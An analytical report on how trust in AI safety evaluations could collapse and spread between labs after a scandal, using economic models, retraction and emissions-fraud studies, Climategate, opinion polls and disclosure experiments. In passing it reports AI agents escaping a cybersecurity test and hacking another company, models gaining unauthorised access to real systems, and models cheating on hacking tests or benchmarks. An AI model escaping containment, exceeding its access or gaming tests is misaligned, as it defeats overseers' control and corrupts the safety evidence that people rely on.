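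The same conditions can sustain two different outcomes. If opportunists behave, clients trust any supplier they have heard nothing bad about, which gives opportunists a reason to keep a clean record. But if opportunists cheat, clients give even suppliers with clean records only the minor job, so opportunists gain nothing from honesty and go on cheating.

Tirole then asked what happens if cheating becomes very profitable for one period only. An invented example that meets the model's conditions shows how the damage can last. Suppose 30% of suppliers are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. Newcomers replace a tenth of all suppliers each year. If a supplier has ever cheated, a client has a 50% chance of finding out. Clients offer the important job only if they are at least 80% sure the work will be honest.

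While opportunists behave well, a supplier with no known offences is 94% likely to be honest. If every opportunist then cheats for one year, those suppliers have something to hide and less reputation to protect, so they keep cheating. The following year, a supplier with a clean record has only a 53% chance of doing honest work, even if every newly arrived opportunist behaves well. That chance would not pass 80% until the tenth year.

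A newcomer would have to stay honest for nine years before clients rewarded it. Suppose the yearly gain from cheating is 30% of the yearly value of being trusted, and the newcomer values each year at 85% of the one before. The newcomer then gains more by cheating from the start, so it cheats. The next year's arrivals face the same choice, and the suspicion never lifts, even after most of the original offenders have gone. A one-year crackdown fails because it ends before clients have grounds to trust a clean record. Tirole presented this as an example of what can happen and did not prove that corruption always rises more easily than it falls.

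AI companies fit the model imperfectly. There are only a few leading labs, and their names and histories are well known, so readers have less need to judge them as a group. But private transcripts make each lab's true record hard to see, and a group's reputation matters because outsiders can't see its members' records clearly. Tirole points out that the group's reputation would play no role if outsiders could observe each member perfectly.

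The Bayesian example also shows the loss of incentive. An honest pass lowers the reader's estimate of danger by 16 percentage points when m is 0.05, but by only 11 when m is 0.30. If a lab expects readers to discount its results because of what other labs did, it can expect a careful and expensive test to earn it less credibility than before.

In another version of the model, a firm's customers cannot tell which worker made the product, so they judge the firm by its average quality. Workers take care because the firm can dismiss those who do not. Similarly, readers of a system card seldom know who ran a particular biology test, so they depend on the lab to notice poor work and act on it.

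### How far doubt has spread in practice

Three studies have measured the damage to people or products that were linked to a scandal but, as far as anyone knew at the time, had no part in it. All three use a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the linked group after the scandal and subtracts the change in a similar group without the link. This removes trends that affected both groups.

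One link is a shared topic. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) began with 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009. They found earlier papers on closely related subjects using keywords that professional indexers assign, and dropped any that shared an author with the retracted paper. For comparison, they took the papers printed immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue.

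The retracted papers lost 69% of their yearly citations relative to comparison papers. Related papers lost 5.7%. The loss per related paper was small, but a retracted paper with invalid findings had about 60 related papers on average, and their citation losses grew over time with no sign of recovery. Scientists also published fewer new papers in the affected fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell even more sharply.

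Scientists can also come under suspicion because they once worked with someone found guilty of misconduct. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens studied 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, found a scientist guilty. They compared 856 people who had written papers with the culprits in the previous five years, but had not worked on the tainted research, with 1,149 former collaborators of scientists who had similar grants and no finding against them. Citations to the culprits' collaborators, excluding papers written with the culprit, fell by 8 to 9% relative to the comparison group. The number of papers these collaborators published did not fall significantly, so a drop in effort is an unlikely explanation.

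In an interview with Retraction Watch, *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), the two researchers said that their result is causal if one accepts the assumptions of their statistical models. However, the drop began the year before the official finding. They attribute this to rumours during the investigation, which is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the two groups had already begun to diverge for some other reason. It is reassuring that the groups were similar in the two years before the drop, but two years is a short record.

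The third link is nationality. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that made them run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) combined a difference-in-differences analysis with a demand model, which infers from purchases how much buyers value each car. After the scandal, buyers valued other German manufacturers' cars $2,057 less on average, and the spillover cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%.

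These percentages are not on a common scale, and none of the studies measured belief directly. A scientist loses almost nothing by leaving out a citation, and may do so for tactical reasons while still believing the paper. A buyer undecided between two similar cars may reject one after coming to like it a little less, so a small loss of esteem can cause a large loss of sales.

### Who suffers most

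Azoulay and colleagues sorted the retractions by whether the findings still stood. Related papers lost no citations when the findings remained valid, as in retractions for plagiarism or accidental double printing. Related papers lost 8.7% of their citations when the findings were doubtful and 6.2% when the findings were clearly invalid, though the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

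Within the clearly invalid group, related papers lost 7.8% after fraud and, on average, nothing after an honest mistake. In both cases scientists had learned that a published result was worthless, so the extra loss must come from something else that scientists infer or fear after a fraud. One possibility, which fits the Beta example, is that fraud suggests others in the field are cheating too, whereas a mistake may be a one-off.

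For AI evaluations, this suggests that a lab caught hiding bad results would harm its competitors more than a lab that made a coding error would. But readers may be wrong to take honest errors so lightly. Azoulay and colleagues mention contaminated cell lines, where one innocent mistake can spoil the work of many laboratories. A faulty grading program used by several AI labs could spoil their evaluations in much the same way.

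The most closely related papers accounted for most of the loss, as did papers published within three years of the retraction. In the fields where the most papers had appeared shortly before the retraction, the loss was 14.4%, compared with 3.4% in other fields. AI evaluation is a crowded field and most of its evidence is recent, so if it follows this pattern, it would be among the more vulnerable.

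In Hussinger and Pellens's study, an established reputation gave former collaborators some protection. The least-cited quarter lost 34% of their citations, the next quarter lost 20%, the third lost about 11%, and the most-cited quarter had no significant loss. People seem to judge someone by their associations when they know little else about them. A small new evaluator could therefore suffer more from another organisation's misconduct than a large lab with a long public record, even if the evaluator's methods were better.

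Collaborators, by contrast, did not clearly lose more when the scandal was bigger, meaning that the culprit had to correct or retract more papers or that those papers were more prominent. But all the cases were serious enough for a federal finding of misconduct, so the study cannot show how people react to minor ones.

### Whether the wider loss was deserved

Neighbours can lose trust because readers have learned something about them, or because readers do not want to be associated with them. Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by comparing citations from universities with citations from companies. They reasoned that a drug company will pursue a promising line of research even if it has become unfashionable, whereas academics depend more on their colleagues' good opinion.

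Academics and company scientists cut their citations to the retracted papers by about the same amount. But academics also cited related papers less, while company scientists hardly did. If the retractions had revealed that the related work was unreliable, company scientists should have avoided it too. The difference appeared only in research that no patent had cited, which made up more than 90% of the related papers. This suggests that concern for reputation explains part of the fall in citations to related papers, although the researchers could not measure how much.

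A stem-cell scandal shows how such caution can delay useful research. In 2005 a team led by the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang reported that it had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, and investigators later found fraud. Some researchers left the field. Two years after the original paper, a group at Harvard published evidence that some of the team's lesser claims pointed to a useful method, which others had been slow to explore.

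Hussinger and Pellens also consider most of the penalty on former collaborators wasteful, though they accept that an individual reader may be rational to use association as a rough guide. The Office of Research Integrity publishes the names of those it finds guilty and describes what they did, so readers could tell culprits from bystanders, yet the bystanders still lost citations. Hussinger and Pellens warn that this discourages people from reporting misconduct by colleagues, because whoever reports it may share the disgrace. An AI lab's employee, or an evaluator with a contract from that lab, could be discouraged for the same reason.

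The car case points the other way, because buyers who became suspicious of Mercedes-Benz after the Volkswagen scandal turned out to be right. In September 2020 the US authorities filed a settlement with Mercedes's parent company, Daimler. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Daimler AG and Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*, the case concerned cheating on emissions tests and undisclosed software or devices in about 250,000 diesel vehicles. Buyers could not have known this in 2015, and avoiding Mercedes because of what Volkswagen had done might have seemed unfair. But the companies faced similar rules and similar temptations, and in those conditions one case should raise the estimate for the rest. Since the suspicion was justified for at least one other German manufacturer, the estimated spillover cannot be treated as a measure of harm to innocent companies.

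### When rivals gain instead

A scandal also leads people to look for alternatives, so a rival may gain more customers than it loses to suspicion. Suppose one lab is caught rigging a test and loses 40 customers, 20 of whom move to a rival while the rest stop using such AI models. The rival gains customers overall if suspicion drives away fewer than 20 of its own.

Azoulay and colleagues found both effects. After a retraction, citations to older papers that the retracted paper had cited rose by 6.1% relative to the comparison papers. Scientists who stayed in the field seem to have gone back to the last solid work before the false result. Citations to papers that had built on the retracted one fell by 14.8%. Across the field, the losses outweighed the gains because few papers could benefit.

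A rival is more likely to gain when customers need the product anyway, when the fault looks specific to the company at fault, and when the rival can show that its own evidence doesn't depend on the same source. Businesses that have built AI models into their work meet the first condition, since many would find it easier to switch suppliers than to do without the models. It is harder for a rival to show that its evidence doesn't depend on the same source while the transcripts that would prove it stay private.

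Sales are a poor guide to trust in such a market. A company that needs a working model by Monday might move its business to a second lab even though it believes the safety claims in that lab's system card less than it did before.

### Labs that share an evaluator, a benchmark or a method

Nationality and past acquaintance are weak links, and readers have to guess what they imply. AI labs often have closer links, because several labs' results may depend on the same organisation, set of questions or piece of code. If one of these has a flaw, readers can work out which results it affects.

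Two tests provide weaker evidence when they share an evaluator, even before anyone finds a flaw. Suppose a model passes two tests of the kind described at the start of this section, each with a 5% chance that the pass was guaranteed. If two unrelated evaluators ran the tests, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to 0.6%. If the same evaluator ran both, and whatever guaranteed one pass would have guaranteed the other, the second pass adds less evidence and the chance falls only to 1.6%.

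The danger is greater across a whole industry. If ten labs all use one evaluator that has a 5% chance of being unsound, there is a 5% chance that all ten results are worthless, compared with almost no chance if each lab uses a separate evaluator with an independent 5% chance of being unsound. Sharing also has an advantage, because readers learn something about all ten labs from every check on the common evaluator, and one repair benefits them all.

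How the doubt should travel depends on what the labs share:

- **A method.** METR's mistaken penalty was no reason to trust any of the labs less, and readers needed to doubt the old time horizons only until METR published the corrected ones.
- **A benchmark.** When one model passes a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online, the same loophole is open to every other model tested with web access. The other scores need checking, even if their developers did nothing wrong. A lab that blocked web access has a good reason to ask for an exemption from that doubt.
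- **An evaluator.** If a third-party evaluator had falsified results for one client, all its reports would come into question, including those that were unfavourable to a lab. A lab that had also commissioned tests from an unrelated evaluator would keep that part of its evidence.

Doubt spreads differently when a lab reports results selectively, because the fault lies with whoever chose what to publish. The Llama 4 episode gave readers a reason to doubt Meta's other claims, but much less reason to doubt a competitor just because LMArena had rated both companies' models. However, if a competitor had also used the site's private testing, its ratings deserved a second look, even if no one had accused that company of selective reporting.

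## Forecasting how the public will react

The scientists who stopped citing a paper and the buyers who avoided German cars were close to a scandal or had money at stake. Most people, by contrast, will never open a system card and would hear about a flawed safety evaluation, if at all, from a headline or a politician. The best-measured precedent for how such news spreads is Climategate, a dispute over climate scientists' emails that opinion researchers tracked almost from the start.

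### What Climategate did to trust in scientists

In November 2009, a few weeks before a United Nations climate summit, someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the University of East Anglia in England. Critics alleged that the emails showed climate scientists conspiring to manipulate data, and the episode became known as Climategate. The phrase they quoted most, "hide the decline", came from a 1999 email about a graph. The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which fell after about 1960 while thermometers showed warming, so the scientist had used thermometer readings for the later years. Specialists could argue about whether the graph was misleading, but to anyone who knew nothing about tree rings, the phrase sounded like an admission that the world was cooling. Several investigations later found no support for the charge of manipulation, so Climategate is more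 like the unfounded accusation against the invented company Harrow than the discovery of its hidden 0.85.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared a national survey of Americans from 2008 with one from the weeks after the Climategate emails were released. Belief in global warming, concern about it and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly, and the researchers concluded that Climategate was partly responsible. Among people who had followed the story, 53% said they trusted climate scientists less because of it and 5% said they trusted them more. Trust fell mainly among people with strongly individualistic or politically conservative views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

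The Political Psychology Research Group at Stanford University found much less damage. According to its *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans in June 2010 remembered hearing something about Climategate, and 71% of them could not recall any details. Only 9% of Americans said Climategate showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

The two results are closer than they look, because the 53% is a share of people who followed the story, while the 9% is a share of everyone. If a third of adults had followed it, 53% of them would be about 18% of the population, which is twice the Stanford figure rather than six times. Wording probably explains some of the remaining gap, since people are more willing to say that they trust someone less than to say that nobody should trust them. The Stanford group also ran its survey about seven months after the release, when some people had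 forgotten the story or heard the scientists' defence.

Each method has a weakness. A fall between 2008 and early 2010 could have causes other than the emails, and Leiserowitz and colleagues considered several, including the recession, a new president and Congress, and unusual winter weather. Asking people directly whether the emails changed their minds avoids that problem, but it works only if they know the answer. Someone who had never trusted climate scientists might well say that the emails had lowered their trust.

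### How long the loss lasted

The Stanford group also argued that trust had not wavered, because the share of Americans who trusted scientists at least moderately on the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. Those figures make a lasting collapse unlikely, but they are 14 years apart and can't rule out a dip of a year or two. They also concern environmental scientists in general, whom people may have continued to trust while doubting the scientists who wrote the emails.

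British polls suggest that concern about climate change suffered more than trust in climate scientists. YouGov found that the share of Britons who called climate change a serious and urgent problem fell from 37% in 2009 to 28% in 2010. It was still only 27% in 2012, although the recession may have been the main reason. In 2012, 65% trusted senior climate scientists to tell the truth about climate change, and in 2013, 69% did. YouGov had not asked that question before Climategate, so trust may have fallen and recovered by 2012.

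### The weather presenters who passed the news on

Local television meteorologists were an important link between climate scientists and the public. In one survey, 56% of Americans trusted them as a source on global warming, while 36% trusted the mainstream news media. In *“Climategate” Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011) surveyed meteorologists six to ten weeks after the Climategate story broke. Of 1,373 eligible members of two professional associations, 571 answered at least part of the questionnaire.

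About 82% of respondents had heard of Climategate, compared with the third of the public who remembered it that June. Among those who had followed the story at least a little, 42% said it made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 2% said it made them more certain that it was, and the rest reported no effect.

The answers differed sharply by politics. The story made 57% of conservatives more doubtful about global warming, compared with 43% of moderates and 15% of liberals. It had that effect on 74% of those who already thought global warming was not happening and on 25% of those who thought it was. Professional certification made no significant difference to how the meteorologists reacted.

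Maibach and colleagues explain this as motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept welcome evidence readily and look for faults in the rest. Under Bayes' rule, two people who agree on what the emails mean should change their odds by the same factor, whatever they believed beforehand. Such different reactions therefore suggest that people interpreted the emails differently, which partly supports that explanation. But they may also have heard different accounts. Conservatives were more than twice as likely as liberals to follow the story very closely, and some probably did so through commentators who were hostile to the scientists. The story also affected some people who didn't want to hear it, such as the quarter of believers who became more doubtful.

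In a scandal over an AI evaluation, technology journalists, popular commentators and the staff who choose software for their employers would play a part similar to the meteorologists'. They know more than the general public but seldom specialise in evaluation. Judging by the meteorologists' answers, some technical training would not necessarily make these groups neutral.

### From the discovery to the public

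Leiserowitz and colleagues analysed Climategate using the social amplification of risk framework. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues proposed the framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why some small hazards cause great alarm while some large ones cause little. In this framework, news of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, campaign groups and friends, who choose what to pass on and add their own interpretations. This can strengthen or weaken the alarm. People's reactions have further effects, such as lost sales, new laws or suspicion of similar products, which can do more damage than the original event.

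A flawed AI evaluation would go through much the same stages, starting with someone finding the flaw. METR found its mistaken penalty itself and published the corrected time horizons with an explanation, which left little for anyone else to reveal. In a leak, the leaker chooses the timing and the extracts, and the organisation has to respond to a story that is already spreading.

Specialists then judge how serious the flaw is. If they quickly agree that it is minor, reporters may drop the story. Open disagreement tends to increase alarm, and specialists in AI evaluation often disagree for good reasons, as they did in the two audits of Cybench.

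Reporters have to fit the result into a headline. When the AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating, the headlines said that every model had cheated. This was true, but no model had tried to cheat in more than about 14% of runs. Political groups then use the story to argue for something they already want, such as passing or defeating a law. Most people hear of the flaw only after several other people have interpreted it for them.

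The framework is better at organising a case after the fact than at predicting one. It identifies the stations but not which stories they will amplify, so almost any outcome can be made to fit. For forecasting, it is most useful as a list of the places where a story might stop spreading. Most flaws in evaluations probably never become known outside specialist circles.

### When the correction comes late

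People may also have finished talking about a result by the time someone corrects it. In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers and compared them with similar unretracted papers from the same journals. After publication, the retracted papers received more attention than the others on social media, in the news and in reference works such as Wikipedia. By the time they were retracted, interest in their findings had largely faded and people were mainly discussing the retraction. Retracting a paper therefore did little to limit the spread of its results.

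The comparison does not show that false results are naturally more popular, because famous papers attract more scrutiny, which may lead to more retractions. Encouragingly, Twitter users were more critical of the papers that journals later retracted, which suggests that some readers had noticed problems. In AI, a score gets most of its attention when the model is released, so a correction months later would probably miss many of the people who saw the original.

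A false result can do a lot of harm before it is corrected, as happened with a paper on the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published the paper, by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues, about 12 children with bowel and developmental disorders. In eight cases, the parents or a doctor had linked the start of the behavioural problems to the vaccine. The paper stated that it had not proved a connection, but Wakefield told reporters that parents should have the option of separate vaccines.

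Readers did not know that Wakefield was receiving money through a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, or that the paper misreported the children's medical histories. The journalist Brian Deer revealed the payments in 2004, and ten of the authors withdrew the paper's interpretation soon afterwards. The journal did not retract the whole paper until 2010. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. It began to rise the following year and returned to its earlier level in about 2012, so the retraction cannot have started the recovery.

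Climategate and the Wakefield affair show that public trust can be a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. Climate scientists lost trust within weeks over a charge that investigators did not uphold, and false data on a vaccine influenced parents for years. If outsiders could not check an AI company's falsely reassuring safety result, people could also believe it for years and keep using the model.

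### Where opinion of AI companies starts

Americans already have little trust in AI companies and strongly favour outside checks. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both subjects, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes the poll's sample. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a week earlier. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) gives a more recent Pew Research Center figure, and Gallup (2026) has asked a related question for several years.

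| Poll of US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 people, ±3.5 points | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% have a lot or some; 74% have not so much or none at all |
| Same poll | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support; 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026; 1,277 people online, ±3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
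| Pew, November 2026 | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence, lower than for any other group in the survey |
| Gallup, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% have a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 |

Quinnipiac's question about standards includes one drawback, slower development, but not who would set them or what they would require. Support might be lower for a specific proposal. Still, people do not seem to support standards only because they overlook the trade-off. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

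Other polls measure unease about the technology rather than distrust of the companies. In the summer, Pew found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% did not trust AI much or at all. In October, Hale (2026) reported that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI companies (*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

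None of these questions is about safety evaluations. In November, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy, in general, they rate the heads of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Someone could give them the lowest rating and still believe a test by an outside institute, or rate them highly without knowing such tests exist.

### Who would hear, and who would change their mind

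These figures allow a rough forecast of how far trust in AI companies' leaders would fall after a scandal. Suppose that 24% of adults trust them, as in Quinnipiac's poll. The fall in percentage points is then:

24 × (share of adults who hear of the scandal) × (share of trusting hearers who stop trusting)

A third of Americans remembered Climategate, which is one benchmark for the share of the public who would hear about a credibility shock. A higher benchmark is the 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who had kept up with reports of leading AI companies' calls for a slowdown. A technical correction such as METR's would reach far fewer people, and the 5% in the table is a guess.

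The 53% figure is a high estimate of the share who stop trusting, because people who trust someone less may still trust them somewhat. The Stanford survey suggests a lower estimate. In that survey, 9% of respondents concluded that climate scientists should not be trusted. If all of them remembered Climategate, they were about 27% of the respondents who remembered it.

| Prominence of the scandal | Share who hear | Fall if 27% stop trusting | Fall if 53% stop trusting |
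|---|---|---|---|
| Technical correction | 5% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| As memorable as Climategate | 33% | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| As widely followed as the calls for a slowdown | 69% | 4.5 points | 8.8 points |

A four-point fall is about the smallest that two polls of Quinnipiac's size can distinguish from chance. A scandal as prominent as Climategate could therefore do real damage to public trust that an ordinary poll would miss.

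The estimates assume that people who trust the companies are as likely to hear the news as people who do not. Among meteorologists, those who already rejected global warming followed Climategate most closely, so people who trust the companies may be less likely to hear the news, and trust would then fall less than estimated. But Climategate involved academics and an unproven charge. Proof that a company had hidden a dangerous result could persuade more people, especially if they already suspected its motives.

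In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled cybersecurity test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The story received wide coverage, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, little changed from March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be due to chance. The test failed to contain the agents rather than producing a misleading score, and neither question measured trust in the companies. Even so, the results make it less plausible that news of a flawed score would, on its own, transform national opinion.

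### Whether low trust leaves less to lose

In one sense, existing distrust limits how much further a scandal can reduce trust. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, so no scandal could lower their answer. Similarly, in the earlier example of a passed safety test, a reader who already suspected that the pass was guaranteed took less reassurance from it, and so has less to revise when the test proves worthless.

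But trust that is already low can still fall. Gallup's figure dropped four points in a year, after two years of gradual improvement, and the drop was especially large among younger adults. National averages can also miss changes among the people whose trust matters most in practice. If a regulator or a large customer stopped believing a company's system cards, the effect could be considerable even if it didn't show up in any poll.

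Public confidence in independent checks may have further to fall than trust in the companies. Claims Journal reports that AI executives and President Trump agreed on 29 September 2026 to voluntary measures that included third-party safety assessments. If a lab were then caught hiding a bad result, many people would see another reason to want such assessments. But if a third-party evaluator were caught altering results for a client, the scandal would discredit a safeguard that 86% of Americans say they want. Low trust in the companies would not prevent that loss of confidence, and might make it worse by leaving people with nobody to believe.

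### Opposite uses of the same flaw

The climate scientists in the Climategate emails had been warning of danger, so people who stopped trusting them had less reason to worry. AI companies reassure the public about their own models but also warn about AI in general. A scandal could therefore increase or reduce public fear of AI, depending on which message it discredits.

Campaigners for regulation could present Harrow's hidden 0.85 as proof that companies conceal danger. Their opponents could equally present an error like METR's penalty, which made the strongest models look more capable than they were, as proof that the danger is invented. Both sides could use some flaws, such as a model cheating on a hacking test. One side could argue that the model is out of control, and the other that its score overstates its hacking ability. Both could be right, but the public would still not know from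 either claim how dangerous the model is.

Democrats' and Republicans' views on AI overlap more than these two arguments might suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Many people in both parties would therefore be receptive to evidence of hidden danger. Evidence of exaggerated danger would probably appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats, because Republicans are less likely to think that AI is developing too fast.

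The reaction could also depend on which company was at fault. John Gerzema, chief executive of the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) in May that the AI firms in its survey, except Anthropic, had "all shifted to the right". If people's loyalties to AI companies follow party lines, some Republicans might be quicker to condemn a flaw in Anthropic's evaluations than the same flaw in a competitor's, and some Democrats might do the reverse. A poll taken after such a scandal should ask whether people now think the model is more or less dangerous, as well as whether they trust the company, because two groups could report the same loss of trust but draw opposite conclusions about the risk.

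## Disclosing the flaw and announcing reforms

An organisation that finds a flaw in its own safety evidence often knows about it before anyone else. It must then decide when to disclose the flaw, who should speak, how much to admit and what to promise. Most research on these choices concerns scientists and job applicants, but several disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 show how one AI company made them.

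### Disclosing at once or waiting

Scientists who retract a paper usually lose citations to their earlier work, but those who report the mistake themselves seem not to. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared citations to the earlier work of scientists who had retracted a paper with citations to closely matched papers. Citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but they did not fall when the scientists had reported the problem themselves.

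However, the scientists chose whether to report their errors, and the errors of those who did were probably more often honest than the errors of those who waited for someone to catch them. Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists rarely held honest mistakes against related work either. Some of the protection may therefore come from the error being honest rather than from reporting it. If so, a company that had hidden bad results could not expect the same leniency for confessing.

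An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read different statements. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, ran two studies with 702 people in all. In the first, participants read an invented interview in which a psychologist volunteered either that he now doubted one of his old studies because it had weaknesses, or that the study had none. Readers rated the self-critical psychologist higher on integrity and benevolence, and similarly on expertise. But the difference might have arisen because candour raised his ratings, or because sounding overconfident lowered them in the other version.

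The second study added an interview in which the researcher did not mention doubts at all. Readers rated him from 1 to 6:

| Rating | Said he had no doubts | Did not mention doubts | Said he had doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, so expressing doubt did him no harm but did not clearly help him either. Insisting that the old results were definite lowered every rating. The comparison also favors silence, because those readers did not know there was anything to disclose. A company that keeps quiet can expect the ratings in the middle column only until someone else finds the flaw.

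The doubts in these interviews were mild, and an outright mistake may do more damage. In an earlier experiment that Altenmüller and colleagues discuss, a science blogger who admitted an error in a post came across as less expert but as having more integrity and benevolence. A lab that admits its grading program was broken could see a similar effect.

The best argument for waiting to disclose a flaw is that early accounts are often wrong, and a company that has to correct its first account gives reporters a second story. But by the time the full account is ready, most of the people who saw the original score may have stopped paying attention, and someone else may have reported the flaw first. The company can avoid most of these problems by announcing early that the result is unreliable and listing what it does not yet know.

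Declining to comment on a public accusation works badly. In two laboratory studies reported in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found that declining to comment, like an apology, left the suspicion of guilt in place and, like a denial, gave no sign that the accused would do better.

### Who should speak

The evidence on whether the speaker matters is thin because these studies did not compare speakers. In all of them, scientists spoke about their own work, so the findings apply best to statements from the people who ran the evaluation. A press officer's statement might do less to persuade readers that anyone responsible has accepted the fault.

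The choice is harder when two organisations share the fault. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic could have let the partner take the blame, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it attributed the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as to poor security. The AI Security Institute published its own account of a separate incident in August, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

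Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review its August risk report, giving the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the 24-minute review found the section it assessed largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also objected that Anthropic had redacted every detail of an especially informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, which it left unchanged.

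Anthropic published criticism of its own safety reporting, which few companies do. But it also trained the reviewer, chose the reviewer's question and decided what to publish, so readers have little reason to consider the review independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of the company's safety reports but had not asked for one.

### What to admit

The best wording depends on whether people doubt the speaker's competence or integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004), participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a tax return in her previous job that understated a client's income. In some versions, she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in others of breaking them on purpose to please the client. She either apologised or denied responsibility.

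An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but the reverse was true when the accusation was dishonesty. The researchers attribute this to how people interpret the two kinds of failure. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so a single mistake is weak evidence against someone who promises to learn from it. Most people think that honest people never cheat, so they treat an admission of even one dishonest act as proof of bad character.

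Denying everything may not be the best response for a company accused of hiding results. In the same experiments, when later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, participants trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied the charge. The reverse was true when the evidence showed that she was innocent.

Denial is therefore a gamble for anyone who is guilty. Suppose it leaves trust 10 points higher than an apology would if the charge is never proved, but 30 points lower if it is. On average, denial then preserves more trust whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. Because AI companies keep most transcripts private, a dishonest one might reasonably put its chance of exposure below that. This is an argument for outside checks that make exposure more likely. A guilty company still should not deny the charge, because a successful denial would leave the public trusting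 an organisation that did not deserve it.

An innocent company should deny the charge plainly and release whatever evidence it can. A company that deliberately concealed a problem will be tempted to call the concealment a mistake, because people forgive mistakes more easily. Outsiders can best test that story with a record of who knew about the problem and when.

### What to promise

A single scientist who promises reform can gain a great deal of trust. Altenmüller and colleagues also varied whether the psychologist planned to adopt open data and preregistration (recording a study's design and analysis before seeing the results). When he had no doubts about his old study, readers rated his integrity and benevolence at 3.44 on average if he refused, 4.65 if he would apply some of the reforms and 4.84 if he would apply many. In the second study, readers rated the credibility of a researcher's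 future work at 3.46 if he refused to reform, 3.76 if he was undecided and 4.31 if he promised to reform.

The difference between "some" and "many" could easily be due to chance, so a modest promise worked about as well as an ambitious one. Readers could not know whether he would keep it. A company could win the same goodwill by promising a small reform and never carrying it out, so the response to an announcement is a poor measure of whether the problem has gone away.

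Promises made on behalf of a whole field have been much less successful. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen and colleagues (2020) told some participants that researchers had replicated 39 of 100 psychology studies and told others that the figure was 83. The first group trusted psychologists much less. In three further experiments, Wingen and colleagues tried to restore trust by describing open-science reforms, explaining why studies had failed to replicate, or combining both with news that replication rates had recovered. None of these increased trust.

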